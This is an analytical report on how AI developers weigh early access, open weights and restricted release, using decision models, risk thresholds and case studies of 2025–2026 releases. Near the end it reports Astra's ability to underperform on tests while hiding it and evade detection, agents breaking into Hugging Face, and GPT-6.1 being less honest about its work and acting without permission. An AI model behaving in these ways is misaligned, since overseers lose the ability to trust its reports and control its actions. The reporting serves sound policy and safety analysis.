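At the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, defenders need 4.8 months on average to deploy. Their chance of deploying in time is 42% with a three-month window, 60% with six months and 70% with a year. A window longer than a year barely helps, because attackers find a substitute first 28% of the time however long the developer waits. Commey also gives a worse case, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. The defenders' chance is then 11% with a one-year window and cannot exceed 1 in 9 with any window.

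Early access does best in the baseline, but this depends on how fast defenders and attackers work. If defenders needed more than about six months on average, or if sophisticated attackers needed less than about nine, the best early-access window would be zero and the developer should publish safeguarded weights immediately.

### How often each policy wins

Commey also varied thirteen inputs at once, using 2,048 points spread across ranges that he chose.

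| Policy | Share of points where it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights, few restrictions | 6.8% |

Early access often won narrowly, by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins. The attackers' substitution rate, which the paper's title is about, mattered less than some other inputs. Controlled access's share of wins fell from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for that rate. It fell from 31.5% to 6.5% between the lowest and highest quarters for the benefits of release, and rose from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters for opportunistic misuse.

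Controlled access rose from 7.7% of points in the narrow ranges to 32.3% in the wide ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The wide ranges include cases with no extra benefit from release, much more misuse and larger one-time losses, all of which favour control. All three designs fix the discount rate and the number of defenders each policy reaches, and none allows safeguarded open weights to bring more benefits than minimally restricted ones.

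### Landolt and colleagues' game

Landolt and colleagues treat release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks, from 0 to 48, defenders will have the new model before attackers get it. It can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks. Until attackers get the new model, they use the previous generation.

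One defender and one attacker then compete over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. Each week the attacker uses a working exploit, it does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of unpatched installations. The patch reaches 11% of installations a week, which matches the software industry's average of 63 days to fix a flaw.

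The researchers find each side's best strategy by working backwards from the last week. The developer's payoff starts at zero and falls by the amount of damage, by 0.05 for each step the defender attempts, and by 0.05 for each week the developer keeps the model from attackers.

The table shows the estimated weekly chances of success for two models made by Anthropic.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
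|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 22% weekly chance of success takes 1 / 0.22, or 4.5 weeks, on average. An attacker with Opus 4.6 therefore needs an average of 11.7 weeks to find a single flaw and write an exploit for it, and one with Mythos Preview needs 7.1. The defender needs 13.2 weeks to ship a patch with Opus 4.6 and 10.2 with Mythos Preview. Giving Mythos Preview to both sides saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3. If only the defender has it, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks on average, sooner than the 11.7 weeks an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs for an exploit.

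Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the attacker's AI and the defender's matters more than how capable both are. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. It was −9.47 when the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6. The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but by its estimates that advantage is recent. If both sides used GPT-4o, the defender would take 35 weeks on average to ship a patch, and the attacker would take 39 weeks to write an exploit.

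For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks, which improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. The penalty for the delay was 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 longer could add only about 0.3 more to the defender's welfare, while each extra week would increase the penalty by 0.05.

The 24-week result is for two flaws. For one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. The robustness test also used one flaw. The researchers drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four successive model upgrades, and early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and lowest for the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two models with similar estimated rates. Because the researchers drew the rates for the old and new models independently, Opus 4.6 would be worse than Opus 4.5 at writing exploits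 in about a third of the draws for that upgrade.

Landolt and colleagues say they could not find public data on the loss from delay, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 per week from those for which the best window was neither zero nor the whole period. With two flaws, a 24-week window is better than immediate public release only if the loss from each week of delay is less than 3.48 / 24, or 0.145, which is about a seventh of the damage one exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch. A developer that expects to lose more than this each week should consider a shorter window or none.

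### Estimating inputs with a panel of language-model personas

Nobody can observe the weekly success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had five copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, estimate them. They told each copy to act as a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies read benchmark results and the developers' own reports on their models, then gave an estimate of each rate with reasons.

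The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who also wrote *The Oracle's Gambit* with two other people. It imitates a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning and then revise. A human Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz tested their version by hiding some published benchmark scores and asking the personas to predict them. GPT-5.1's average error was between 4.5 and 5.7 percentage points on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Its estimates of how much AI would help people write malware differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

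These tests support using the method to predict benchmark scores and match human opinion. They don't show that it can predict how often a real attacker succeeds in a given week, and the human panels could be wrong too. The method also understates uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz found that final answers differed by only 0.5 points on average between personas running on the same model, but by 4.4 points when the same persona ran on different models. They recommend using the disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues instead drew their 150 sets of rates from the spread among five personas on one model, so the true range of rates is probably wider than the one used to produce the 80% to 95% figure.

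### Evidence on the speed of defenders and attackers

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and their experience suggests that patching flaws is now slower than finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and firms that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. That count may leave out patches that maintainers made without an announcement, and Anthropic expected many more to follow. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Mozilla, which could patch its own software, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

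The backlog grew over the following months. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list in November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The list also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. So 217 is a poor estimate of how much protection early access has produced, but it suggests that open-source maintainers can't keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption, now receives about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

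Neither model includes such a queue. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender works on at most three flaws, and in Commey's model the average time to deploy doesn't depend on how many flaws defenders find. Anthropic admitted more defenders in June, when it invited about 150 more organisations. Doing so increases coverage in Commey's model, but it won't speed up patches if the new organisations send their findings to the same few maintainers.

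*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some evidence on how soon attackers can find substitutes. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In Commey's baseline, early access is best only if attackers need at least nine months, which is longer than the current gap. But AISI measured the gap between release dates, and attackers may take longer to put a new model to use. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in capability from Mythos Preview, so defenders may have longer in that case.

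### Where the two models agree and disagree

With their central inputs, both models favour giving defenders a head start over giving everyone the AI system at once. In both, the head start helps only if defenders turn it into working protection faster than attackers catch up. Landolt and colleagues found that the chances of writing and testing a patch affected the defender's welfare more than any of the attacker's rates did. A developer planning early access should therefore measure how quickly its chosen defenders ship patches, whichever model it prefers.

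The two models differ on how dependable early access is, mainly because of what each leaves out. Early access is best in at least 80% of draws in one model and in 31.3% of points in the other, and the baseline windows are 24 weeks and 1.72 years. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can't get the new capability until the developer releases it. Their game also leaves out opportunistic attackers, lasting loss from published weights and any benefit of release except the avoided cost of delay. Commey includes all of these but has to invent most of the numbers.

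Landolt and colleagues make other simplifying assumptions that they expect to be harmless or cautious. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes the defender stronger than a real one. The attacker cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking, which probably exaggerates the harm. They argue that the benefit of early access comes from the capability gap and so doesn't depend on the defender's unrealistic knowledge, but they haven't solved a version of the model in which the defender lacks that knowledge.

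Early access wins 95% of draws, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because every draw uses the same rules. If attackers stole the model or found a substitute in week 10 of a 24-week window, the developer would bear the downsides of the other 14 weeks without gaining any further head start. No draw includes this possibility, but Commey's model does. In it, early access is no longer the best policy if attackers can find a substitute in less than about nine months.

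The models' results also differ when they share an assumption. If sophisticated attackers in Commey's model could never get a substitute, as in Landolt and colleagues' game, and his other baseline inputs stayed the same, controlled access would score best, at −0.50. Early access would score −0.80 even with the longest window allowed, because Commey's version must end in open weights within two years, which would give those attackers a capability they could not otherwise get.

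Agreement between the two models is stronger evidence than repeated sampling in one of them, but only on points where they could have disagreed. For example, neither model includes the possibility that defenders given early access leak the AI system, so both would favour early access too strongly if leaks were likely. The models are also not fully independent, because Commey had read Landolt and colleagues' paper and included early access in his own comparison.

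For the choice in the running example, the most important omission is a hosted model that the developer opens to everyone after the window. If hosting removed the one-time loss in Commey's baseline and left his figures for safeguarded open weights otherwise unchanged, immediate general access would score −0.73, better than any period of early access followed by general access. This estimate is rough because hosting would also give up some of the benefits of open weights and make misuse easier to stop. But it suggests that much of the case for a defenders-only window in Commey's model comes from postponing an irreversible release.

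## When developers, regulators and the public value outcomes differently

The calculations so far give each option a single score for everyone affected. But a developer collects the revenue from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if the protections fail. Two parties can therefore accept the same estimates of p and H and still want different options.

### A developer that counts a tenth of the harm

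Suppose the developer in the running example counts all of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because most victims of an attack could never prove which AI system the attackers had used. General access is worth 1 − 0.1x to the developer, limited access 0.4 − 0.01x and delay 0. The developer prefers general access until x reaches 0.6 / 0.09, or about 6.7, then limited access until x reaches 40, and delay above that. A planner who counts all the harm switches to limited access at about 0.67 and to delay at 4.

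| Expected harm, x | Planner's choice | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | General access | General access |
| 0.67 to 4 | Limited access | General access |
| 4 to 6.7 | Delay | General access |
| 6.7 to 40 | Delay | Limited access |
| Above 40 | Delay | Delay |

They agree only when x is below 0.67 or above 40. For example, x would be 40 if a failure with an H of 200 had a 20% chance of happening.

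The board estimates that x is between 0.2 and 4, which leaves the planner unsure whether to choose general or limited access. For the developer, general access is the best option throughout that range. It could run every sensitivity test on p and H and truthfully report that its choice never changed. That result should not reassure a regulator, because the tests did not vary the share of harm that the developer counts. At x = 4, choosing general over limited access makes the developer better off by 0.24 and everyone else worse off by 3.24.

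Developers don't receive all the benefit either, since customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. A party that counts a share s of the benefits and a share k of the harm switches options at s/k times the planner's values of x, so its choice depends on the ratio of the two shares. A developer that counts 10% of each chooses as the planner would, while one that counts 20% of the benefits and 10% of the harm switches at twice the planner's values, 1.3 and 8.

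A regulator may be more cautious than the planner, because voters might blame it for a disaster but not for a medicine that nobody discovered. If it counted all the harm and only a quarter of the benefits, it would end general access at an x of 0.17 and require delay when x exceeded 1. Someone who expects no benefit from the system would want delay whenever there was any risk.

The developer's share of the harm also depends on the size of the failure, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose H is 100, so a failure does 100 units of harm under general access and 10 under limited access, and the developer goes bankrupt after losing 10. It loses 10 units either way, so limited access doesn't reduce its loss. If it counts all the benefits, it prefers general to limited access at any p, and prefers waiting only when p is above 10%. The planner would choose general access only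 when p is below 0.67%.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would bring their choices closer to the planner's without requiring a regulator to estimate p, but a developer that goes bankrupt can't pay for all the harm. Another option is for everyone else to pay the developer to restrict access. At x = 2, moving from general to limited access leaves the developer that counts a tenth of the harm 0.42 worse off and everyone else 1.62 better off, so they could compensate the developer and still gain. But the people at risk are scattered around the world and can't negotiate, and a government that paid on their behalf would reward companies for threatening to be careless.

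### How competition adds to the problem

Competition gives a developer another reason to discount the harm of its own release. If a rival is about to release a similar system, the developer may reason that 90% of the harm would happen anyway, and that the rival would get the revenue if the developer waited. The developer then counts all of its own benefit but only a tenth of the harm, as in the example above, and its rival can reason the same way.

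*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology, where each advance risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage rise in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster. Suppose a month's progress carries a 3% chance of disaster and would raise profits by 5% for a firm with a close rival but by 2% for a firm with none. The firm without a rival stops, while the one with a rival may continue. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop, which would make disaster certain. The firms count only their own losses, so their choices would differ even more from the public's if a disaster also harmed other people.

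### Setting a limit in advance

Some people would prefer a regulator to set a risk limit before any release and hold every developer to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe how this works in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The company estimates the risk, and if the estimate is above the limit, it adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Some other industries already have risk limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

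People may support the same limit for different reasons. Some may see it as a convenient summary of a trade-off, others as a refusal to trade lives for benefits, and others as protection for people who never agreed to the risk.

### A limit as a trade-off worked out beforehand

When the developer is choosing between two options, any limit on p implies a value of H. The break-even probability for general over limited access is 0.67 / H, so a board that caps p at 1% for general access is choosing as if H were 67, or about 33,000 deaths under the earlier assumptions about money. A cap of 0.1% implies an H of 667. The implied value also depends on the alternative to general access. If the developer would otherwise wait, a 1% cap implies an H of 100.

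Working out the trade-off early helps because the company does not yet have a finished product or a revenue forecast to protect. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue, once they have found a risk, that it is acceptable. A regulator's cap also constrains a developer that discounts harm. If H is 67, a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would choose general access at any p up to 10%, but the cap would limit p to 1%.

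But the trade-off is correct only for the release that the regulator had in mind. If the next system brings twice the benefit and a failure would do the same harm, the break-even probability is 2%, and a fixed 1% cap would forbid a release with a 1.5% probability of failure, even though it is the better choice on the same scores. The cap is also wrong if H isn't 67. With an H of 20 and a p of 1.1%, it forbids general access worth 0.78 and allows only limited access worth 0.38. With an H of 200 and a p of 0.9%, it permits general access worth −0.8 when limited access is worth 0.22. A cap on expected harm would adjust for H, but the regulator would then need an estimate of H, which people disagree about.

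*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. The benefits of these activities are unlikely to differ by a factor of 100,000, so the limits probably don't reflect careful trade-offs. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

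Some limits are deliberately stricter on large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people can be at most 1 in 100,000, falling to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely. A rough utility model can include the same aversion to large accidents by making the harm score rise with the square of the number of deaths.

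A single limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it has complied. If H is 67, cutting p from 0.9% to 0.1% is worth about half a unit, or three months of general access, but a 1% limit doesn't require it. Many industries therefore use two limits. Above the higher one, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two, the company must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Critics say this rule is vague and makes companies too cautious.

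Limits also tempt companies to underestimate risk. A developer whose honest estimate of p is 1.2% has an incentive to argue for 0.9% if that would put it below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the estimate among assessors, so that one estimates how much the system helps someone think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps them obtain the materials, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total below the limit.

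### A limit as a refusal to trade lives for benefits

At x = 0.67, the planner is indifferent between general and limited access. If all the harm consists of deaths, general access gives customers an extra $3 billion of benefits on the earlier assumptions and causes 300 more deaths on average. Someone can accept these figures and still object that saving customers time is not a reason to let 300 people die, however many millions of customers benefit.

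A board can test whether it holds this view by asking whether it would loosen the limit for a system that was twice as useful. If so, it is treating the limit as a trade-off. If it would keep the limit even for a system ten times as useful, its members think that benefits can't justify at least some harms. Such a board shouldn't score those harms in units of customer benefit, because it would reject the resulting conclusions.

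Taken literally, though, a refusal ever to exchange a life for a benefit rules out almost everything. Delay carries no risk in the running example, so the board would have to delay at any p above zero. A 1% cap doesn't follow this rule, because it still accepts up to about 330 deaths on average if H is 67. The board would also need to explain why 0.9% is acceptable and 1.1% is not. A 0.9% chance of tens of thousands of deaths is too large to fall under an exemption for very small risks, such as the UK's broadly acceptable level. Delay can also lead to deaths, as in RAND's study of self-driving cars, and a board that looks only at the risk of release would overlook them.

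A more moderate view is that only lives saved can outweigh deaths. Suppose lives saved, for instance through better medical advice, make up a tenth of the benefit of each kind of access. General access is then worth 0.1 − x and limited access 0.04 − 0.1x, so the board should choose limited over general access when x is above 0.067 and delay when it is above 0.4. A rough utility model can represent this view by scoring all other benefits at zero. The result is much more cautious than the planner's, but it allows some risk and counts the people who would die because of a delay.

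### A limit as protection for people who did not consent

Customers choose to use an AI system and gain something from it, but someone who dies in an attack it made possible may never have used it. Like Bostrom's averages, the planner's calculation doesn't show who gains and who loses, and nobody has to compensate the losers. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the conditions that can make a risk acceptable, and note that fairness and human rights, as well as utility, can shape limits. US oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

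Regulators often limit each person's risk of death, commonly to 1 in a million a year. That works for the neighbours of a chemical plant, but it is a weak limit for a risk spread over 8 billion people. Over six months, it would allow an average of 4,000 deaths worldwide, equivalent to an x of 8, which is twice the level at which the planner would choose delay. The limit would be far stricter if the likely victims all lived in one city of 5 million people, where a 1% chance of 33,000 deaths would give each resident a risk of about 66 in a million. A regulator concerned with global risks therefore also needs a limit on total deaths.

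The main objection to requiring consent is that nobody can ask billions of people, and any one of them would have a veto. People routinely impose risks on each other without consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, and most people accept this because they benefit from living in a society with cars. Delaying a system also affects people without their consent, including patients it would have helped.

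A limit could substitute for consent if it reflected what people would accept, but whether it does depends on who sets it. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when deciding how much risk to impose on society. A developer can change a limit it set for itself, and outsiders would then lose that protection.

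### What developers' frameworks leave out

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods that risk managers use to choose between options. These include cost-benefit analysis, decision trees, multi-criteria analysis (weighted scores on several objectives) and robust decision making, which looks for options that do well in many possible futures. They found that the suitability of these methods for the most advanced AI systems is largely untested. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, because it doesn't handle unquantifiable harms well.

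That criticism is fair, but a numerical risk limit has the same weakness, since it can't cover a harm that nobody can quantify. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, and use risk limits to help set them. In the running example, if p is 1.5% and the regulator caps x at 0.67, general access should end once a failure could cause harm greater than 44. Specialists would then estimate the level of ability at which a model's failure could cause that much harm, and that level would become the threshold.

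Developers have mostly not stated how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%. None of the companies stated a limit that combined the severity of harm with its probability.

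OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. In the running example, $200 billion of damage is an H of 40, which gives a break-even probability of 1.7%. A policy that gives only the severity is compatible with a probability cap of 0.01%, 1.7% or 20%. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A failure that just reached the $1 billion threshold would have an H of only 0.2, and general access would be better than limited access even if failure were certain. If xAI means that it would hold back a valuable product to prevent such a failure, it can't be following the planner's calculation.

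Meta and Anthropic were among the companies that assessed their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similar model without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. These policies use the same reasoning as the two competing developers described above.

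These scores are limited as evidence because Stelling and colleagues judged published documents, and a company may be more or less strict in private than on paper. The scoring also involved judgment, and the criteria came from a framework that one of the assessors had helped to propose. The finding that no policy stated an acceptable probability of harm is less open to dispute than the percentages, because anyone can check it. A Californian law, SB 53, may discourage companies from stating such a probability. It lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, and a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one.

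### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. Following it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

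A company that signs the code must write down and justify its criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It must assess the risks before putting a model on the market and, if they are not acceptable by those criteria, add protections and assess them again. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of Measure 4.2, the decision whether to release a model depends on whether the risks are acceptable. This is a limit on risk, not a comparison of benefits with harms, though a company could consider benefits when choosing its criteria.

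The EU's Code of Practice requires a limit but lets each company choose the level. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must define measurable levels of risk in advance, in terms of what the model can do. They need not state a probability of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Companies must include a safety margin for errors in their assessments, which many existing frameworks lack. For instance, if a company's limit on p were 1% and its estimates could be too low by a factor of two, it would have to stop at an estimate of 0.5%.

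A company can also revise its criteria if it records what it changed and why. It has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which may be long after it has test results and sales forecasts. The code calls for companies to describe whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and a company can answer that they don't.

A developer that counts a tenth of the harm could therefore adopt a limit ten times looser than the planner's and follow it. The main check is the EU's AI Office, which receives the full framework and the company's reasons for its criteria. To challenge a limit that is too loose, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, because the code does not set a numerical level.

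## How release decisions of 2025 and 2026 were justified

Developers have publicly explained several recent release decisions, usually describing test results and safeguards in detail. However, the tests provide only some of the inputs for the running example's calculation.

### Publishing the weights of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Published weights cannot be taken back, so OpenAI first fine-tuned the models as a malicious user might and tested the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI published gpt-oss even though it had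 concluded that doing so could add new biological risk.

The comparison with o3 shows how capable gpt-oss is, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3. An attacker who wanted to avoid monitoring would otherwise have downloaded a DeepSeek or Kimi model, so those models are the right baseline. The test may also be too easy to separate the models. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and models with similar scores may differ on harder work.

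OpenAI's customers could already use o3, so hosting gpt-oss would have added little. Most of its benefit came from letting people adapt it and run it themselves. A developer that expects some added harm and publishes anyway must think this benefit is larger than the harm. OpenAI cannot reverse the release of gpt-oss, so new evidence could only change what it does with its next open model.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

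In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Zhang cites this as an example of the "if-then" rules in company safety policies, under which a model that crosses a high enough capability threshold may not be released publicly. A company can apply such a rule without estimating benefits.

The choice to limit access still implies something about how a company weighs benefits and harms. Suppose general access would produce 1 unit of benefit beyond the models customers already have, and x units of expected harm. If giving access to only 50 organisations would produce 5% of that benefit and 1% of that harm, limited access is worth 0.05 − 0.01x and general access is worth 1 − x. General access is better when x is below 0.96, so a company that prefers such a narrow release is acting as if general access would do about as much harm as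 good, or more. The inference fails if the company had another reason to limit access, such as too little computing power to serve everyone.

If a developer limits access to give defenders time, it should review the restriction when more time no longer leads to more patches. The backlog among open-source maintainers suggests that patching can stall well before defenders have fixed most of the flaws.

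### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens Astra's release to that of Mythos. However, Anthropic restricted the whole Mythos model, while OpenAI soon opened Astra to ordinary customers and restricted its strongest cyber functions.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. It had delayed parts of the development and release for several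 weeks, and now believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A company that treats such doubt as a reason for caution does not have to estimate a probability, but it still has to decide whether to add a safeguard, delay the release or limit access.

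OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access to the cyber functions included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

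The running example has no option like this. Suppose the restricted functions provide 5% of the benefit, and a share s of the harm remains after the restriction. The option is worth 0.95 − sx. If s is 0.1, it is worth 0.93 at an x of 0.2 and 0.55 at an x of 4, the two ends of the board's range, and is better than general access, limited access or delay at both. It is the best option across the whole range as long as s is below about 0.24. If s is 0.5, limited access becomes better once x passes 1.4. The argument for OpenAI's approach therefore depends on how much harm remains when attackers try to get around the restriction.

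In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hard cyber requests designed to get past its training, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures exclude the filters and monitors that OpenAI adds. Astra refuses more often, but it is also more capable, so each failure could do more harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world security challenges set by the testing company Irregular, while Sol solved 34. The share of hard requests that succeeded fell by a factor of 4.8, and the number of solved challenges rose by a factor of 2.5. If p and H moved in the same proportions, Astra's expected harm would be about half of Sol's. This is a crude estimate because p also depends on how often attackers retry, and H depends mostly on a few of the worst attacks.

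Nearly all the comparisons in *Path to Astra* are with Sol, and none are with a rival's system or open weights, so it doesn't show how much risk Astra adds to what attackers could do with other companies' models. OpenAI does say that for each of its catastrophic scenarios it assessed how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs. One scenario is an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Damage of $10 billion is an H of only 2 on the running example's scale, but the damage could be far larger.

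OpenAI also measured how much the restriction hinders defenders. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws rose to 100%. In a biology test by SecureBio, an outside organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. If there were 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the change would block about 2,200 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The change would be worthwhile only if answering a harmful request were at least 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

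OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the overhead only as "significant compute cost", but The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts it at 20% of computing power. If computing power limits how many customers OpenAI can serve, a 20% overhead means serving a sixth fewer requests. The monitoring would then be worthwhile only if it prevented harm at least as great as the value of those requests. OpenAI may also value it for other reasons, such as reassuring customers after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

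OpenAI reports that Astra was much better than Sol at underperforming on tests and hiding it when asked to, and says it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model tried. OpenAI has seen Astra do this mainly when instructed to, but the finding still weakens the evidence that Astra behaves well and any estimate of p or H that relies on its test results.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* gives a probability of severe harm, a value for the benefits or a break-even point. OpenAI based the decision on an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary without details that could help attackers. The public record therefore does not show whether anyone at OpenAI compared the options numerically. Publishing a break-even probability would not help attackers in this way, because it would not reveal how to get past a filter.

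OpenAI has said more about when it would widen access to Astra than when it would narrow it. Fortune reported that the company would admit more defenders once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing misuse. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI is willing to slow down if protections are insufficient, but names no result that would make it withdraw the model.

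### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the plan on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

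The right comparison for GPT-6.1 was with GPT-6 Astra, which customers could continue to use. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have raised the benefit of general access by 10%, and the expected harm from GPT-6 was half its benefit. A 20% rise in expected harm would then have cancelled the whole gain. A small regression in safety can therefore justify holding back a small upgrade, even if the developer was right to release the original model.

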